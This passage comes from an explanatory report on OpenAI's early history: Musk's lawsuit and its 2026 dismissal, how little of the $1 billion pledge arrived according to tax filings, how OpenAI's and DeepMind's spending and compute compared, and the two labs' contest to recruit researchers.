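Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the lab's founding mission. Most of the emails above became public because of the dispute. They are good evidence in one respect, because the people writing them were trying to get something done and could hardly have been preparing for a trial years later. But both sides chose what to publish and emphasize, and both had a great deal to gain from that choice.

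In March 2024 OpenAI (2024) answered Musk with a post that quoted Sutskever's "less open" email to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. The quotation in the post's main text ends just before the remark about recruitment. The full email still supports OpenAI's point, but the remark makes the early openness look more like a tactic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of worse editing. Musk's filing had said that in a 2017 call he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic, but the longer notes of the call show him discussing how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company with a philanthropic purpose. The fuller text clearly helps OpenAI here, although OpenAI also chose which pages of Brockman's journal to print.

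Sources quote OpenAI's founding articles of incorporation differently. Field quotes articles filed on December 8, 2015, under which OpenAI will seek to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit when applicable. Musk's complaint quotes a 2015 version in which OpenAI will seek to "open source" it. Field's version is probably a later amendment. The difference matters in a dispute about whether OpenAI promised openness. The words "when applicable" appear in both versions, so the founders qualified the commitment from the beginning.

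Other parts of the story are poorly documented. The emails come mainly from Musk and the OpenAI founders, so they show what these people feared about Google and DeepMind but not what Page or Hassabis intended. Phone calls and dinners are known only from people's memories, and by 2026 the witnesses had strong reasons to remember them in particular ways. Musk was running xAI, a competing AI company, when he testified about Page. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk was nursing "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle, but this was a lawyer's argument, not testimony about 2015, and it concerns why Musk sued more than why he helped start the lab. Altman's word was also open to doubt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that witnesses at the trial had called him dishonest.

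The jury rejected Musk's claims on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026), all nine jurors agreed that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

Musk had brought two main claims to trial. The first, breach of charitable trust, was that OpenAI had misused money he gave for a charitable purpose. The second, unjust enrichment, was that the defendants had profited unfairly from it. The law allowed two or three years to sue, depending on the claim (The Ringer, 2026). The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had met those deadlines, and once they found that he had not, they had no reason to go on. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI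 loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the verdict form contains answers only about timing. A related claim against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, also failed.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that he would have a hard time because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on those (Fortune, 2026). In July he won an order that could lead to a hearing of his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Those claims concern competition between AI companies, so they are unlikely to reveal much more about OpenAI's founding in 2015.

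The verdict leaves open whether the founders promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit or publish its work. Musk claimed he had given money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers came closest to answering that question before the trial. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. She called emails in the case "highly suggestive" but insufficient by themselves, and said it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she sent the case to trial but still found the evidence unclear, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports.

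Musk's emails make it harder to believe that the second condition existed in 2015, because three weeks before the announcement he had suggested an ordinary company alongside the nonprofit. His "Yup" to Sutskever also makes it less likely that he expected OpenAI to publish everything forever. Neither email proves that he would have accepted the company OpenAI later became. If the jury had reached these questions, it would have had to decide whether his donations came with legal conditions, which is a narrower question than why he and the others wanted the lab to exist.

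## How much of OpenAI's $1 billion pledge arrived?

OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding commitments in December 2015. Its nonprofit had received $96.9 million in donations by the end of 2018, and the total had reached $133.2 million, or 13.3% of the pledge, by the end of 2021. The founders had chosen the $1 billion figure less than three weeks before the announcement, largely for how it would sound.

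### From $100 million to $1 billion

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI's March 2024 post responding to Musk's lawsuit. On November 22, 2015, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Musk replied that evening that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing a $1 billion funding commitment. "This is real," he wrote, and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

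He was probably right that $100 million would have looked small, since Google had paid more than six times as much for DeepMind alone.

The announcement named nine donors. Six were people: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator. The others were Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business; Infosys, an Indian technology company; and YC Research, a nonprofit set up by Y Combinator. According to the announcement, "these funders have committed $1 billion" in total, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The Future of Life Institute (2015), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, republished the text on the same day.

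The announcement said donors had "committed" $1 billion, but it gave no amount for any donor, no payment schedule and no way for OpenAI to demand the money. Musk's promise to make up the difference was in a private email. In practice, each donor decided how much to give and when, and could stop.

Fortune (2015) described the pledge on launch day as "the $1 billion donated." Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a commitment by Musk of as much as $1 billion. This is closer to what Musk had promised privately than to the announcement, which credited the sum to all nine donors.

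### What the tax returns show

US nonprofits report their income, spending and top salaries each year in a public tax return called Form 990. The contributions below come from OpenAI's returns, collected on the *Openai Inc* page of the news organization ProPublica's nonprofit database. The running totals and percentages are calculated from those contributions.

| Year | Contributions | Total so far | Share of $1 billion |
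|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $13.8 million | 1.4% |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $47.0 million | 4.7% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $96.9 million | 9.7% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $130.5 million | 13.1% |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $133.2 million | 13.3% |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $133.2 million | 13.3% |

In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) gave the same total of about $133.2 million for 2016 to 2020. Once the lab had found investors in 2019, the nonprofit received almost no donations apart from about $5 million in 2023. Its total at the end of 2024 was $138.2 million.

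By the end of 2018, OpenAI had raised almost exactly $100 million from donors, the amount Altman and Brockman had originally planned. The other $900 million of the pledge had not arrived.

The donors had set no deadline and OpenAI had said it would need little at first, so the missing money was not simply a broken promise. But the tax returns suggest that OpenAI could not draw on the rest when it wanted to. A nonprofit normally records a binding promise as money owed to it, yet OpenAI's total assets at the end of 2016 were $2.7 million. When Musk withheld his quarterly payment during an argument over control in 2017, OpenAI needed Hoffman to cover salaries and operations, which should not have been necessary if it could have collected the remaining $950 million.

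### Who gave the money

The public versions of OpenAI's Form 990s do not show who gave what, because charities must report large donors to the tax authorities but can keep the names from the public. Donations also passed through other organizations, which makes them harder to trace. OpenAI did not yet have tax-exempt status when it started, so its early donors gave to YC.org, a tax-exempt nonprofit linked to Y Combinator that could pass the money on. Musk later gave through donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction, but the fund legally owns the gift and the donor can only advise it where to send the money.

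Because Musk gave through YC.org and the funds, OpenAI argued that he had never made a cash donation to OpenAI and so could not sue over one. The judge was not persuaded. In her January 2026 ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she noted that nobody had identified a case in which YC.org or the funds failed to pass his money on. These gifts can therefore be counted as Musk's.

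Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was the second-largest donor whose contribution is public, though it was not among the nine in the announcement. It gave $30 million, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger grant in response. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took charge of overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but the grant in effect gave it influence over OpenAI, and it expected to gain more from this partnership than from the research its money paid for.

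The grant also means that the usual percentages overstate how much of the pledge arrived. Without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, the total by 2021 falls to about $103 million, so the nine named donors had given at most 10.3% of what they promised. If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, they had given at most 7.7% by the end of 2018.

Altman's contribution is less clear. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from him. But OpenAI's total debts at the end of that year were just $92,657, according to ProPublica. By then OpenAI must have repaid the loan, or Altman must have forgiven it, or he had never handed over the full amount. Forgiving a loan is in effect a donation, so any forgiven part should appear in the $13.8 million in contributions that OpenAI reported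 for 2016. Musk's quarterly gifts probably made up at least $10 million of that, which would leave at most about $3.8 million that could have come from forgiving Altman's loan. The $10 million is therefore better read as an amount he had made available than as one he gave.

Musk's $38 million and Open Philanthropy's $30 million make up just over half of the $133.2 million. The other $65 million or so came from Hoffman, Altman and other donors whose individual amounts are not public. Roughly $36 million of that, more than half, must have come in 2018, OpenAI's best year for donations, when Musk was paying only rent and Open Philanthropy gave $10 million.

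### Musk's total

Musk has given very different figures for his donations. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million, Fortune (2023) reported. A year later OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. The Next Web, describing his testimony at the 2026 trial, put his donations at roughly $44 million. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him on the witness stand whether he had contributed anywhere near $1 billion, Musk answered, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," according to Bloomberg.

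The tax returns are enough to rule out a $100 million contribution from Musk. OpenAI's donors gave a total of $47.0 million in 2016 and 2017. Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts by the end of 2017, and after he left the board in February 2018 he paid just under $10 million more, all of it for the office. Even if he had been the only donor in the first two years, he would have given less than $60 million. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's first $10 million brings the limit below $50 million.

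Of the lower figures, $38 million has the best support. Burke (2026), in *Elon Musk seeking up to $134 billion from OpenAI, Microsoft*, reports that Musk's expert witness, who had reason to count as much as he could, used it to calculate what OpenAI and Microsoft owed Musk. The judge also treated the figure as undisputed. In her order, published on FindLaw, she attributed most of it to payments of $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office space between September 2016 and September 2020. Subtracting the rent leaves $25.3 million, or about five quarterly payments. This fits the testimony of Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, that the payments lasted about a year, as Courthouse News reported.

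OpenAI's "less than $45M" is consistent with both $38 million and $44 million, but the $6 million difference between those two figures is harder to explain. Musk also bought Teslas for four OpenAI employees and told the court he paid full price, but four cars would account for only a small part of the difference.

Musk gave about 29% of all the donations OpenAI received up to 2021, but a much larger share at the start. Brockman's notes of a November 2017 meeting, which OpenAI published, record Musk complaining that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions" and that people named on OpenAI's website had not contributed. By then he had given about $28 million, which is 60% of the donations OpenAI reported for 2016 and 2017. His share at the time of the meeting would have been 70% if some of the other gifts arrived in the last weeks of 2017, so his complaint was roughly accurate.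 It also shows that Musk, a co-chairman of OpenAI, knew within two years that the pledged money was not arriving.

The complaint, though, seems inconsistent with Musk's own promise to pay whatever the other donors did not. By his last payment in 2020, the donors together had given about $133 million, so his promise, taken literally, left him owing about $867 million. At the trial he said that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, and that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation. "Without me, it would not exist," he told the court. That may well be true, but OpenAI still needed money to pay for compute.

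### Gifts in kind and the Microsoft deal

The table may omit some support for OpenAI. Contributions on Form 990 include money and property but not donated services or the free use of someone else's buildings or equipment. If a cloud company gives a nonprofit a discount on computing, the nonprofit does not report the discount as a contribution. Amazon Web Services, one of the nine donors, sells cloud computing, so part of the original pledge may have arrived as computing time.

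By contrast, the table probably includes Musk's rent payments. At the average rate, nine months of rent in 2020 would have cost about $2.4 million, and OpenAI reported total contributions of $2.7 million that year. If the rent is included, Musk gave about 90% of OpenAI's contributions in 2020, two years after he quit its board.

Y Combinator gave each member of OpenAI's founding team 0.25% of its own stock, worth about $260,000 by the method Brockman used in February 2016 to compare stock with cash bonuses. This made it easier for OpenAI to recruit without spending its donations.

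Microsoft made by far the largest known gift in kind. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent OpenAI's announcement to other executives there the day after it appeared, according to the order in FindLaw. In September 2016 Altman forwarded Musk a draft agreement for Microsoft to sell OpenAI $60 million of compute on Azure, its cloud service, over three years for $10 million. In exchange, OpenAI would try several Microsoft products, suggest improvements and promote them to other researchers and developers.

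Musk wrote back that the terms made him feel "nauseous." He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time without any contract. Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion, but that OpenAI's team wanted to be sure the computers would be available. Four days later Microsoft accepted a version under which OpenAI would help only at its own discretion and either side could end the arrangement at any time. Musk agreed, provided Microsoft did not actively publicize the deal. He thought it was worth far more than $50 million not to look like part of Microsoft's marketing. Microsoft supplied discounted compute that year, and OpenAI named it as a sponsor.

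Under the draft terms, the discount was worth $50 million, more than Musk gave in total and equal to 38% of all donations up to 2021. Its real value was probably lower, because the $60 million was a list price, which large customers rarely pay, and OpenAI may not have used its full allowance. Even counting the whole discount, OpenAI's total support would be only about $183 million, or 18% of the pledge, and Microsoft was not one of the donors who had pledged.

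Microsoft wanted publicity and feedback on its products in return, so the deal was not quite a donation, but it gave Microsoft no claim on OpenAI's future profits. Microsoft, a large competitor of Google, was helping to pay for Google's new rival three years before it invested in OpenAI. OpenAI could get some compute without raising money from investors, as long as a technology company saw an advantage in supplying it.

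### What the headline figure achieved

Musk wanted the $1 billion figure to make OpenAI look like a serious competitor, above all to the researchers it hoped to hire. It cannot have done much to win over the founding team, who had agreed to join before the announcement, although some of them may have heard the figure privately. Sutskever, the most important of them, gave Altman his final answer about an hour before the announcement.

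The day after the launch, OpenAI's founders tried to keep their staff by raising everyone's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asking each person to promise to ignore counteroffers. The $1 billion in pledges made the offer more believable but did not itself increase anyone's pay.

The figure could have mattered more to later recruits, who had to decide whether a new nonprofit could still pay them in a few years. Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher at Google Brain, was earning $165,000 a year plus $600,000 in stock when OpenAI interviewed him in February 2016. He joined that year, and Brockman reported that money was not his main concern. Nobody has shown how much the pledge influenced Goodfellow or anyone else, and its effect would be hard to separate from the appeal of the mission, Musk's fame and the chance to work with Sutskever.

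There is even less evidence that the figure changed what rivals did. DeepMind was preparing its counteroffers before the announcement, so it was reacting to the loss of researchers, and the emails and court records do not show Google or Facebook spending more because of the pledge. Their executives could also read in the announcement that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money. Microsoft responded to the launch by offering help, but Nadella had circulated the whole announcement and may have cared more about the people in it than the sum.

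The pledge may have encouraged some donors and discouraged others. Open Philanthropy generally avoided providing too much of any one organization's budget, and it was comfortable with a $30 million grant partly because OpenAI had significant other funding. At $10 million a year, the grant would still have been about 30% of OpenAI's contributions in 2017 and 20% in 2018. A smaller donor could have seen the $1 billion headline and concluded that OpenAI did not need help.

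Musk increased the figure tenfold because of what Google and Facebook were spending, so OpenAI was competing with them in what it announced. Announcing a larger figure cost the founders nothing, so it is weak evidence that the rivalry was driving up spending in 2015. Donations were much smaller, at $13.8 million in the first year.

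## How much did the two labs spend?

DeepMind spent about 20 times as much as OpenAI in 2016 and about 15 times as much in 2018. OpenAI's expenses from 2016 through 2018 totaled $91.5 million, roughly what DeepMind spent every six weeks in 2018.

### The yearly totals

OpenAI reported its expenses on the same Form 990s as its donations. DeepMind's costs are also public, because it remained a separate British company after the sale, and British law requires private companies above a certain size to disclose their finances. The table compares OpenAI's expenses, from ProPublica, with DeepMind's administrative expenses, which cover nearly all its costs. The dollar figures for DeepMind use each year's average exchange rate, about $1.355 to the pound in 2016, $1.29 in 2017 and $1.335 in 2018.

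| Year | DeepMind | DeepMind in dollars | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £164 million | $222 million | $11.2 million | 20 to 1 |
| 2017 | £333.8 million | $431 million | $28.7 million | 15 to 1 |
| 2018 | £568 million | $758 million | $51.5 million | 15 to 1 |

The ratio fell because OpenAI's spending grew faster from a much smaller base, but the dollar gap more than tripled, from $211 million to $707 million.

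DeepMind's first two figures come from Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions*. Adding a company's revenue to its pre-tax loss gives a rough check on its costs. For 2016, DeepMind's revenue of £40.3 million plus its loss of £126.6 million comes to £166.9 million. That is £2.9 million more than its administrative expenses, and the difference is probably interest. With the higher figure, the ratio between the two labs' spending is still 20 to 1. The same calculation for 2018 gives £573 million, again slightly more than the administrative expenses.

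Sources give two figures for DeepMind's 2017 loss. Business Insider reported £281.9 million before tax, from the 2017 accounts. A year later, *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (Lanxon, 2019) gave £302.2 million for 2017, from the 2018 accounts. The £20.3 million difference is most likely tax, since a company can record a tax charge even in a loss-making year. DeepMind may also have corrected its 2017 figures. Even if the whole difference were extra spending, the ratio for 2017 would only rise to about 16 to 1.

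News reports usually convert DeepMind's accounts to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of publication, which can be a year or so after DeepMind spent the money. The 2018 loss was $572 million in Lanxon's headline, but $628 million at the average exchange rate for 2018.

The two labs' figures for 2019 are not comparable. DeepMind's administrative expenses rose to £717 million, about $915 million, according to City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*. OpenAI's Form 990 for that year shows spending of $3.3 million because it covers only the nonprofit, and most of the lab's staff and costs had moved to the company OpenAI created in March to take investors' money.

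DeepMind spent most of its money on staff. Its staff costs were £44.2 million in 2015, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, and £104.7 million in 2016. They rose to £200 million in 2017 and £398 million in 2018, nine times the 2015 figure. These sums include pay, travel, office equipment and presumably shares in Alphabet. The 2015 figure alone, about $68 million, was six times OpenAI's total spending in 2016.

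DeepMind outspent OpenAI mainly because it was a much larger lab. Spending per person differed much less. DeepMind spent about $615,000 per employee, based on the roughly 700 employees Hassabis reported in 2017. OpenAI spent about $456,000 per employee, based on the 113 listed in its 2018 return, which is copied line by line in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. That count includes everyone who worked there at any point in the year, so OpenAI's true figure per person was higher.

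### How Google paid for DeepMind

Google covered DeepMind's costs partly through fees for its work and partly through loans that helped cover its losses. In 2016 all of DeepMind's revenue came from work for other parts of Alphabet, and in 2017 most of it did, including revenue from work on Google Assistant and on using AI to cool Google's data centers. The 2019 revenue and loss below are from *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020).

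| Year | Revenue | Loss | Revenue as a share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40.3 million | £126.6 million | 25% |
| 2017 | £54.4 million | £281.9 million | 16% |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | £470.2 million | 18% |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | £476.6 million | 37% |

DeepMind's losses, which drew most of the headlines, are a poor measure of how well it was doing because its customers were other Alphabet companies. Alphabet could turn a loss into a profit by having them pay more for the same work. Something like this had happened by 2024. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year, other Alphabet companies paid it £1,325 million for research and development, more than its administrative expenses of £1,114 million, and it made a profit of £174 million. For the earlier years, total expenses are a better guide than losses to what the lab cost Google.

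At the end of 2018, DeepMind had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner. The loan was almost equal to DeepMind's combined losses for 2016, 2017 and 2018, which were £879 million. The match may be partly coincidence, since losses and cash needs differ, but it is consistent with Google lending DeepMind what the fees did not cover.

In 2019 Google Ireland Holdings, a company in the same group as DeepMind, waived repayment of the loans and the interest on them, which totaled £1.1 billion. The Companies House register shows that DeepMind issued new shares on October 24, 2019, and that its directors signed a solvency statement four days later, a step British companies take when they reduce their share capital. These changes may have been part of the same financial reorganization as the waiver.

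Google had already paid out the £1.1 billion covered by the waiver, and DeepMind had spent most of it before 2019. Adding the waived loan to the yearly losses therefore counts the same money twice.

The finance magazine CFO estimated that Google had invested roughly $2 billion in DeepMind by then. That is about the sum of the purchase price and the waived loan, so the estimate seems to leave out the fees. DeepMind's expenses from 2016 to 2019 were about $2.3 billion. Adding the $650 million purchase price brings Google's spending to nearly $3 billion, not counting the lab's costs in 2014 and 2015.

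DeepMind's funding depended largely on Google's goodwill. Its 2018 accounts relied on written assurances that its owner would support it for at least another year, and the accounts for 2019 and 2024 mention similar promises. Such letters are routine for subsidiaries that depend on a parent, but they also show how limited DeepMind's independence was, since it could not have paid its debts without Google.

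### Compute

DeepMind's accounts cover only part of the compute it used, and it is hard to tell how much. In 2016 the lab paid a "management service fee" of £41.1 million, which covered property and the running of its computer systems, among other things. The directors attributed the rise in costs in 2019 partly to technical infrastructure. Google evidently charged DeepMind for some computing, but Google set the price, and the accounts do not show whether it covered the full cost of the chips and data centers.

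DeepMind bought few computers of its own. It spent only about $1.75 million on construction and equipment in 2019, according to AIwire's *DeepMind, Google's AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020), so the machines must have been on Google's books. Andrej Karpathy, the former OpenAI researcher, told Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses had been around $250 million in 2016, excluding compute. His total was close to the $222 million in the accounts. Given the management fee, he was probably wrong that the figure excluded all compute, but it may well have excluded most of it.

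OpenAI's compute costs are easier to follow because it rented from cloud companies. Its cloud bill was about $2.3 million in 2016. That figure is less well documented than the later ones but plausible, because OpenAI had only $4.6 million left that year after paying salaries. The bill rose to $7.9 million in 2017, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, and to $30.6 million in 2018, according to OpenAI's tax return. The table compares these bills with DeepMind's total non-staff spending, which is roughly the upper limit on any compute costs in its accounts.

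| Year | OpenAI's cloud bill | Share of OpenAI's expenses | DeepMind's non-staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.3 million | 20% | $80 million |
| 2017 | $7.9 million | 28% | $173 million |
| 2018 | $30.6 million | 59% | $227 million |

OpenAI's total spending grew by $22.9 million in 2018, and cloud computing accounted for $22.7 million of the increase. Its spending on pay and benefits fell slightly, from $15.8 million to $15.4 million. OpenAI had spent most of its money on researchers in 2017, but in 2018 it spent most of it on computing. Staff made up 60% to 70% of DeepMind's reported expenses in these years, though its spending might have looked more like OpenAI's if Google had charged it the market price for compute.

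OpenAI also used more computing power than its bills show. Besides the discounted compute from Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia gave it the first DGX-1, an AI supercomputer, in August 2016. The machine cut the time for some of OpenAI's processing from six days to two hours.

By 2018 OpenAI was also renting computers from Google, using some of the money donated to keep Google from being the first to reach AGI. That summer it needed 128,000 CPUs (ordinary computer processors, here probably counted by the core) just to train its programs for Dota 2, a video game played in teams. In December Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. The tax return gives only a total for cloud computing, $30.6 million, so Google's share is unclear.

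The most specific figures for the computing power of OpenAI's rivals are guesses that Ilya Sutskever, of OpenAI, emailed to Musk and Greg Brockman on July 12, 2017. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) and Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000. GPUs are chips designed for video games that also suit neural networks because they do many calculations at once. Sutskever wrote that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs for exploring questions and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo.

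At an assumed price of $1 an hour per GPU, OpenAI's entire cloud bill for 2017 would have covered about 900 GPUs running all year, less than 1% of the number Sutskever thought Google Brain had. Microsoft's discount would raise OpenAI's number, perhaps by several times, but it would still be a small fraction of Sutskever's estimate for Google Brain.

Sutskever's estimates may be unreliable. He had left Google about a year and a half earlier, so his first-hand knowledge was out of date. He was also arguing in the same email that OpenAI needed large amounts of capital, and a bigger gap would have strengthened his case. He wrote that Google Brain had "an order of magnitude or two" more GPUs than anyone else, meaning 10 to 100 times as many, but his own numbers give it only five to seven times as many as Facebook.

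Google's money may not have given DeepMind all the compute it wanted. According to the email, Sutskever had heard that when people at Google Brain ran neural networks, they used up the quotas of everyone at DeepMind. If so, Google Brain and DeepMind were competing for the same Google chips.

The email is also some of the better evidence that rivalry affected spending. Sutskever used other labs' chips as a reason for OpenAI to raise more money, and OpenAI's cloud bill nearly quadrupled the following year. But he also thought that past breakthroughs had depended on faster hardware, so OpenAI might have bought more compute even without a rival. There is less evidence that OpenAI drove up DeepMind's budget. DeepMind's staff costs more than doubled in 2016, when OpenAI was new and a twentieth of its size, and nothing in the accounts suggests that OpenAI was the cause.

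### Were these budgets modest?

Both labs were well funded by university standards. Academic research groups usually consisted of a professor and some students funded by grants, and few could have spent $11.2 million in a year, as OpenAI did in 2016. In 2017 DeepMind gave £8.1 million (about $10.4 million) to support AI research at New York University, University College London, Imperial College London and the University of Alberta. This was a small item in DeepMind's accounts but more than OpenAI spent on cloud computing that year.

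Universities could still do important work with much less money. Sutskever thought that, until early 2017, academics had in effect as much compute as companies, because nobody had a good way to run one experiment on many GPUs. A company with thousands of chips could run more experiments than a university but could not run a single one much faster. Then Facebook trained an image-recognition network on 256 GPUs nearly 256 times as fast as on one. After that, a richer lab could run experiments that a poorer one could not finish in a reasonable time.

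Universities were still active in the field in 2018. That January, Karpathy sent Musk a count of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading deep learning conference. Google had submitted 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had each submitted 20 to 30. Karpathy warned that the count was an imperfect measure because some companies cared less about publishing.

DeepMind's budget was also small for its owner. Its expenses in 2016 were just over 1% of the $19 billion Alphabet earned that year, and Google could afford to multiply the lab's budget several times without outside funding. OpenAI, by contrast, spent $1.6 million more than it took in during 2018. It ended that year with net assets of $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks at its 2018 rate of spending.

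Both labs' budgets were tiny compared with the sums of the later investment boom. Anthropic's $6 billion from Amazon and Google in 2023 was about 65 times everything OpenAI had spent from 2016 to 2018. By June 2026, OpenAI had pledged to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030, according to investor documents described by Quartz (2026). Spread evenly, that is about $130 billion a year, more than 4,000 times OpenAI's cloud bill in 2018. At that rate, OpenAI would spend as much as DeepMind's entire 2018 expenses in two days, and as much as its own first three years' spending in about six hours.

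In an earlier letter to OpenAI, the US senator Elizabeth Warren gave an even larger figure for its commitments, roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. This included $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud services, 25,000 times the $10 million that OpenAI was to pay for them under the draft agreement of 2016. The two totals cover different periods and probably different kinds of spending, so the lower one does not necessarily mean OpenAI cut its plans. Both totals are commitments to future spending, while the figures for 2016 to 2018 are for money already spent. Even if OpenAI spent only a tenth of the $600 billion, its average yearly spending on infrastructure would be more than 15 times DeepMind's total spending in 2018.

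## How did DeepMind and OpenAI compete, and where did they cooperate?

DeepMind and OpenAI competed for the same small group of researchers. DeepMind had far more money, but OpenAI could still recruit researchers one at a time. The labs also competed for attention, mostly with programs that played games. Their researchers still cooperated by publishing their methods, using each other's work and writing about AI safety together.

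### The contest for researchers

On the morning of December 11, 2015, about two hours before OpenAI's planned public announcement, Altman emailed Musk to warn that DeepMind was going to make everyone at the new lab "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it." He had heard that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering" researchers at NIPS, which was meeting in Montreal that week. Altman proposed immediately raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain.

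The day after its launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000, a 57% increase on the original $175,000. This is one of the clearest cases of racing in the period, because OpenAI spent more in response to what DeepMind might do. It is less clear what DeepMind did, since Altman was passing on a rumor and the published emails contain no DeepMind offer from that week.

According to Wired's *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, several of Silicon Valley's most powerful companies made OpenAI's recruits last-minute offers large enough to delay its announcement. Wojciech Zaremba, who was joining OpenAI after internships at Google and Facebook, called the money "borderline crazy."

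Google fought hardest for Sutskever. In a September 2025 deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that Page, Google's other co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis all did everything they could to keep Sutskever. Sutskever changed his mind several times, and Musk said that Page stopped speaking to him once Sutskever chose OpenAI. Musk was recalling this ten years later, but a February 2016 email suggests that Google did offer Sutskever a lot of money. In it, Brockman worried about what would happen if Google offered another recruit "the numbers they threw at Ilya."

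That email, which Brockman sent to Musk on February 21, set out what OpenAI was paying and what he knew of its rivals' pay.

| Who | Employer | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000, plus stock in Y Combinator |
| New hires | OpenAI | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
| John Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000, perhaps negotiable to $300,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $765,000, mostly in stock |
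| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook (spoken offer) | About $1.25 million |
| Unnamed researchers | Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock |

DeepMind's offer to Schulman was lower than the salary OpenAI was paying him by then. One offer doesn't show what DeepMind generally paid, and this one may date from before OpenAI's launch. Still, the high figures on Brockman's list came from Facebook, Google and Apple, so OpenAI would have faced expensive competition for staff even without DeepMind.

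Brockman asked whether OpenAI should keep its flat pay scale. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about such a large pay cut. Brockman also expected Google to fight to keep Goodfellow, whom he considered the best person at Google Brain. Musk replied that night, "Let's go higher," and wrote that "we will get whipped by Deepmind" if OpenAI did not get the best people in the world.

OpenAI's tax returns show that it paid some researchers more than its standard offer. Brockman had planned to give Goodfellow the founding team's package, which included a $275,000 salary. OpenAI paid him $808,243 in 2016, according to ProPublica, although he did not start until March. Sutskever received $1.9 million, and Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor on leave from Berkeley, received $425,000. These sums include signing bonuses, Metz (2018) reported in The New York Times. Schulman, who was already on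 the team, received exactly $275,000. OpenAI seems to have kept its flat pay scale for most people and made exceptions for a few stars.

Salaries and benefits made up more than $7 million of the $11 million OpenAI spent in 2016, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*, and Sutskever, Goodfellow and Abbeel together accounted for 28% of all its spending. Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Experts* (2018) quotes Sutskever as saying he had turned down offers worth several times what he accepted. If so, OpenAI had to pay a great deal to be considered, but it did not have to match the highest bid. Tulloch was less willing to accept a pay cut and stayed at Facebook.

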